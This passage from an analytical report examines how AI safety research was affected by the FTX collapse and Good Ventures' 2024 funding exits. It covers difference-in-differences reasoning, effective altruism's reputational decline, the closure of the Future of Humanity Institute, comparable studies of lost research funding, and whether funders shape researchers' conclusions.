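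SFF tries to encourage this kind of variety with matching pledges, which it introduced in 2025. It pays a pledge only if other donors also give to the group, and its algorithm favours applicants who accept these terms. Pledges made up $9.71 million of the $34.33 million it recommended that year, including $719,000 of FAR.AI's $919,000. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, an SFF evaluator thought that most colleagues did not understand how the pledges worked and that applicants could not predict their effects.

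Matching can also make a funding shortfall worse. If SFF matches donations dollar for dollar, a group that fails to raise $100,000 from other donors also loses $100,000 from SFF. The pledge gives the group a good reason to look for new donors while donors are plentiful, but it would double the group's loss if AI share prices fell and those donors cut back together.

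## How far the two shocks count as natural experiments

The main evidence on how AI safety copes when a large donor leaves is what grantees did after November 2022 and June 2024. But much else changed in the same months, so a change that followed a shock may have had another cause. A natural experiment can help if the shock's cause had nothing to do with how well the affected people were doing, a similar group escaped the shock, and someone measured both groups in the same way before and after.

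Economists usually compare the groups with a calculation called difference-in-differences. For example, they could compare research groups that lost Future Fund money in November 2022 with similar groups that never had any.

| Invented example | Papers in 2022 | Papers in 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that lost funding | 40 | 34 | −6 |
| Groups that did not | 44 | 50 | +6 |

The estimated effect is the first change minus the second:

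−6 − (+6) = −12.

The groups that lost funding wrote 6 fewer papers than before, while the other groups wrote 6 more. If the first set would otherwise have grown by the same amount, it would have written 46 papers instead of 34, which puts the loss at 12 papers. Economists call the assumption of equal growth parallel trends. Researchers can't test it directly, because they can't observe what the groups would have written with the funding, so they check whether the two sets of groups followed similar trends in earlier years. That is hard to do for the Future Fund's grantees, since many of their projects were new and the fund lasted less than nine months.

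### The FTX collapse

The cause of the collapse easily meets the standard for a natural experiment, because FTX's failure had nothing to do with the quality of its grantees' research. Most funding cuts are harder to interpret, because funders tend to drop projects that disappoint them.

It is much harder to find a comparison group that was unaffected. AI safety groups that had never taken Future Fund money mostly relied on Open Philanthropy, which had become poorer as Meta's shares fell and had raised its funding bar. The comparison group therefore lost funding too, which makes the collapse look less harmful than it was. Suppose the second set in the invented example would have written 54 papers if Open Philanthropy had kept its old bar. Normal growth would then have been 10 papers, and the first set would have reached 50 without the collapse. The collapse therefore prevented 16 papers, although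 the calculation gives only 12.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Public interest in AI then rose quickly, which probably helped some researchers who had lost FTX funding find jobs or new donors. This effect cancels out in a comparison of two AI safety groups that benefited equally, but not in a comparison of AI safety with biosecurity, or of people who study language models with people who do abstract theory.

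A fairer comparison might use the timing of payments. Two researchers could have won similar grants in the same month, with one paid in full at once and the other still waiting for a second instalment when FTX failed in November. The payment schedule probably had little to do with the quality of their work. However, the fund's published totals do not separate money paid from money promised, and the researcher who had been paid in full then had to worry about clawback.

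### Money or reputation

The collapse also damaged effective altruism's reputation, so an organisation could have lost donors and staff even if it had never received anything from FTX. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (October 2023), a collection of measures, provides the fullest public evidence on this.

| Measure | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| New pledges to Giving What We Can | 2022 level | About 70% lower in 2023 |
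| Monthly donors to EA Funds | Above the year before in every month since 2017 | About 10% below the year before in early 2023, and 20% below by September |
| Rise in EA Funds donors from November to December | 36% on average over five years | 6% in 2022 |
| Subscribers to the effective altruism newsletter | About 290 gained each month | About 150 lost each month |

The newsletter figure probably makes the situation look worse than it was, since the Centre for Effective Altruism later corrected its data and found that subscriber numbers had been flat since mid-2023. 80,000 Hours also supplied more favourable figures after publication. Its website traffic and applications for careers advice fell in the first half of 2023 but recovered in the third quarter.

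Readers suggested other causes for the decline, including high inflation and falling cryptocurrency and share prices. They also argued that some decline was likely anyway, because publicity for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* had made the second half of 2022 unusually good. The study's author replied that Bitcoin had lost about two-thirds of its value before FTX failed and that inflation had been high since 2021, so neither explains a break in November 2022. Falling crypto prices also don't explain why people spent less time on the EA Forum. One reader thought the figures might understate the damage, because interest in AI risk rose so much in 2023 that effective altruism should have grown.

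The argument from timing is convincing up to a point. Luke Freeman, who led Giving What We Can, confirmed that daily numbers of new pledgers and donors fell sharply in mid-November. But he also said that the board of Effective Ventures, the charity's legal home, had told staff to pause their giving-season campaigns around then. The drop could therefore reflect lost faith in effective altruism, fewer people seeing a campaign, or both. Both effects began with FTX's collapse, so we can't separate them by timing alone.

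The author left it to later research to explain why the numbers fell. One suggestion was to count people leaving the newsletter separately from people joining it, since the published figures combined the two. Many departures would point to disillusionment, while a shortage of new readers could come from having less money for outreach.

Surveys give some support to the reputational explanation. In December 2022, 38 percent of respondents in the effective altruism community said the crisis had made them less likely to associate with the community. But respondents were reporting their intentions a month after the collapse, and other scandals followed in early 2023.

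Separating the effects of lost money from those of damaged reputation would require two more groups. The first is researchers who lost FTX grants but had no public connection to effective altruism, so their losses would mostly reflect money. Some of the university researchers with Future Fund grants might qualify. Reputational losses would be clearest in the second group, effective altruist organisations that had never received or expected FTX money. That group would be small, since even organisations without FTX grants were competing for the money that remained. The 2023 study has neither group, and its measures cover effective altruism as a whole, so its 70 percent figure does not estimate what AI safety lost.

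### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, 17 months after FTX failed. The institute, which Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, did some of the earliest academic work on AI risk. The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity*, by a longstanding critic of Bostrom, suggests that Bankman-Fried's disgrace might have affected the university's attitude. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reports that FTX's collapse may have contributed to the closure. Neither source offers evidence beyond the institute's links to effective altruism.

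The Future of Humanity Institute's decline began too early for FTX's failure to be the main explanation. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen its fundraising and hiring from 2020. Before the pandemic it had about 40 staff. By June 2022, five months before FTX failed, staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

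The institute was not short of money either. Open Philanthropy granted it £13.3 million in 2018, but *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) explains that a large part was never spent because the faculty limited hiring. Anders Sandberg worked at the institute for most of its existence and warns that his history is not unbiased. He also accepts some blame on the institute's behalf, admitting that it "did not invest enough in university politics" (quoted in Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper).

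Ough's account is more independent and makes the dispute look less one-sided. University staff found the institute difficult to deal with, and a senior researcher who resigned in 2021 criticised Bostrom's management. At the institute's request, Open Philanthropy asked the vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy, which annoyed the university. In January 2023, Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996 and apologised for it. The university suspended him while it investigated, and cleared him that August. Bostrom told Ough that Oxford said it was closing the institute because it lacked the capacity to manage it, and denied any connection with the email.

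FTX could still have made a small difference to whether the institute survived. Ough describes staff travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas in the summer of 2022, when Bankman-Fried was planning large gifts, and thinks his fraud then harmed their reputation. With a rich new donor, the institute might have left Oxford and survived, but staff had been reluctant to give up the Oxford name. If it had stayed, the faculty's freeze would have made it hard to accept the money.

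A rough comparison with the Global Priorities Institute also suggests that FTX's collapse was not the main cause of the Future of Humanity Institute's closure. The Global Priorities Institute belonged to the same faculty and also had close ties to effective altruism, but it stayed open until 2025. Ough describes it as more conventionally academic. Toby Ord, one of the Future of Humanity Institute's senior researchers, called its end "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. If he is right, the institute would probably have closed even if FTX had survived, and it should not count among the losses from either funding shock.

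### The 2024 exits

Good Ventures chose which subjects to leave, so its exits don't meet the condition that FTX's collapse met. Moskovitz wrote that the cuts fell where he and Tuna had little conviction and saw the most potential for trouble. Other donors may share these concerns, so if groups working on those subjects later struggle to raise money, the concerns may be partly responsible, not just the exits. Digital minds research has the opposite problem, because interest in it was already rising and its later growth could hide harm from Good Ventures' refusal to fund it.

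Good Ventures never published a list of the subjects it exited, so outsiders cannot be certain which groups were affected. The timing is also unclear, because Open Philanthropy gave Lightcone an exit grant in 2023, before the announcement.

Comparing teams inside one organisation avoids some of these difficulties. Rethink Priorities' researchers on insects and on farmed fish had the same managers and the same public reputation, but only the insect work lost Good Ventures' support. However, the fish researchers may have gained from the exits, since the money was to stay within farm animal welfare. A gain in the comparison group makes the loss look too large. In the invented example, suppose the second set would have written only 47 papers without the extra money. Normal growth would then be 3 papers and the true loss 9, but the calculation would still give 12.

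Comparing FTX's grantees with similar organisations it did not fund would tend to understate the damage from its collapse, while comparing the animal research that Good Ventures abandoned with the work it kept would tend to overstate the damage from its exits.

### Better evidence from other fields

Researchers have measured the effects of lost funding much more precisely in American universities. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied the National Institutes of Health's standard research grant, which lasts four or five years and which laboratories can apply to renew. They looked only at renewed grants, more than a fifth of which had a gap of over 30 days before the new money arrived. They compared the laboratories that had such a gap with those that did not.

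In laboratories with a single grant of this kind, a funding gap made staff 3 percentage points more likely to disappear from American tax and earnings records, an increase of almost 40 percent. About half of them seem to have left the country. The effect was largest for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, at 6.1 points, while faculty showed no effect. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20 percent less than peers whose funding was not interrupted.

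Laboratories with several such grants showed no effect on employment or earnings. This is strong evidence that the funding gaps caused the harm, because a hidden difference between laboratories funded late and those funded on time would probably have affected this group too. The Future Fund's collapse offers two cases that fit this pattern. Kettnaker, a doctoral student with one grant, left Cambridge, while the Alignment Research Center, which had other supporters, carried on. Two cases prove little alone, but they seem much less likely to be coincidences when tax records for thousands of laboratory workers show the same pattern.

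The American delays were milder than FTX's failure in that the money eventually came, though staff didn't know it would. Tham and colleagues found that gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. If AI safety is similar, an emergency grant has to arrive within weeks to keep people in the field.

A change of funder can also alter what researchers produce. *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, used records from 22 universities to study temporary cuts of at least 40 percent in federal money for narrow fields of research. It compared affected researchers with others whose fields never had such a cut. Affected researchers published about 15 percent fewer papers, and the lost papers tended to be more basic and more cited. Their chance of being named on a patent roughly doubled, and private funding rose by 29 percent in fields that had any.

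The best explanation is that companies replaced part of the federal money and wanted to own the results. Their contracts often gave them broad rights to the research, whereas federal grants usually left researchers free to publish. This should concern people whose digital minds research now depends on AI companies, but it is less relevant to a move from one foundation to another, because neither foundation is likely to want patents.

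There is less research on charities. Walsh (2025) studied about $5 billion in unrestricted gifts from the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott to 567 nonprofits. Compared with similar organisations, recipients passed on 26 percent of their new spending as grants and spent the rest in proportion to what they were already doing. The gifts apparently made them larger without changing their priorities. But these charities gained a donor, and a charity that has to cut its budget may not cut every activity equally.

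The shortage exists partly because American charities report their major donors to the tax authorities on a confidential form. *"B" is for "Big Gifts"* (Duquette, Kanter and Karol, 2026) uses these forms to provide the first comprehensive map of which large donors support which charities. The records run from 2010 to 2023, so such data might eventually show what usually happens when a charity's main donor leaves.

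### Whether funders shape conclusions

Losing funding can shrink a research group without changing what its members believe. Showing that a funder also influences conclusions would call for evidence that people changed their research questions, withheld findings or opinions, or moved their forecasts towards the funder's.

The evidence is clearest on research questions. Sandberg writes that in the Future of Humanity Institute's early years, staff sometimes had to work on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". A later partnership with the insurer Amlin led them to study whether insurers' use of the same catastrophe models exposed them all to the same failure. Sandberg thought the work useful but not a natural fit. He says Open Philanthropy's money had the opposite effect, because it was unrestricted and let researchers choose what mattered most to them. A large donor can therefore widen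 a group's choices, at least while the two agree about what matters.

Self-censorship is harder to detect, but economists recently had an unusual chance to look for it. In early 2025 the press published lists of words, including "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis", that American agencies were using to screen research grants. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) collected 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026 and compared those from universities that relied heavily on federal research money with those from other American universities.

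After the lists appeared, the share of papers using a listed word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by about 2.5 percentage points more at universities that relied on federal money. About half the fall came from papers whose main question concerned one of these subjects, so economists were probably not just choosing safer synonyms. The fall also appeared among papers that acknowledged no federal funding, so some economists seem to have avoided subjects the government disliked even in work it did not fund.

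The result is suggestive but not overwhelming. When Rohner and colleagues classified economists only by their own university, leaving out their co-authors' universities, the fall was just 1.2 points and could have been due to chance. They also measured which subjects economists wrote about, not whether economists changed the conclusions they reported. A government that had cancelled or suspended almost 2,000 science grants is also more frightening than a foundation that leaves a few areas.

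The same method would not work for Good Ventures, because Rohner and colleagues needed a public list to know which words to count. Secrecy could also make self-censorship worse, since researchers who do not know which topics are off limits may avoid a wider range of them.

Moskovitz's acknowledgement that his decisions had a chilling effect is the most direct evidence about AI safety. However, he was accepting Habryka's account of how people felt, explaining that he did not work in the same offices and trusted Habryka's impression over his own, so their statements are closer to one observation than to two. Habryka offered to message him further examples as they came up, but private messages would not help anyone else judge how common the problem was. The acknowledgement also does not specify whether people had dropped a subject, stayed quiet about it or only felt less welcome.

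There is almost no evidence on whether pressure from funders changes researchers' forecasts. Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest rewarded several critics of its outlook, which counts a little against the idea that it pays only for agreement, but the winners did not need the prize to keep their jobs. The change of funders after November 2022 is also a weak test, because Beckstead's published estimates fell within the range held by Open Philanthropy's judges. A researcher who moved from one funder to the other might have had no reason to adjust their forecasts, even under pressure.

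Funders and grantees may also agree because the same arguments convinced them both. A foundation worried about AI looks for people who work on the problem, and most of them chose that work because they were already worried. Distinguishing this from pressure would require forecasts that researchers recorded before they applied for money, and similar forecasts from people who never received any. Even with those forecasts, changes of view after FTX's collapse would be hard to attribute to the loss of funding, because ChatGPT's release within weeks of the collapse gave everyone a good reason to change their minds.

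A funder can change the balance of opinion in a field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose ten researchers study the same risk. Five put it at 30 percent and five at 5 percent, so the average is 17.5 percent. A funder who finds the higher estimate more persuasive renews four grants in the first group and one in the second, and the other five researchers leave. The average among those who remain is 25 percent, although nobody has hidden a view or felt any pressure. The numbers are invented, but the departures are realistic, because Tham and colleagues found that many junior scientists left after a gap in a single grant. A survey of people still working in the field would miss this effect because it would not reach those who had left.
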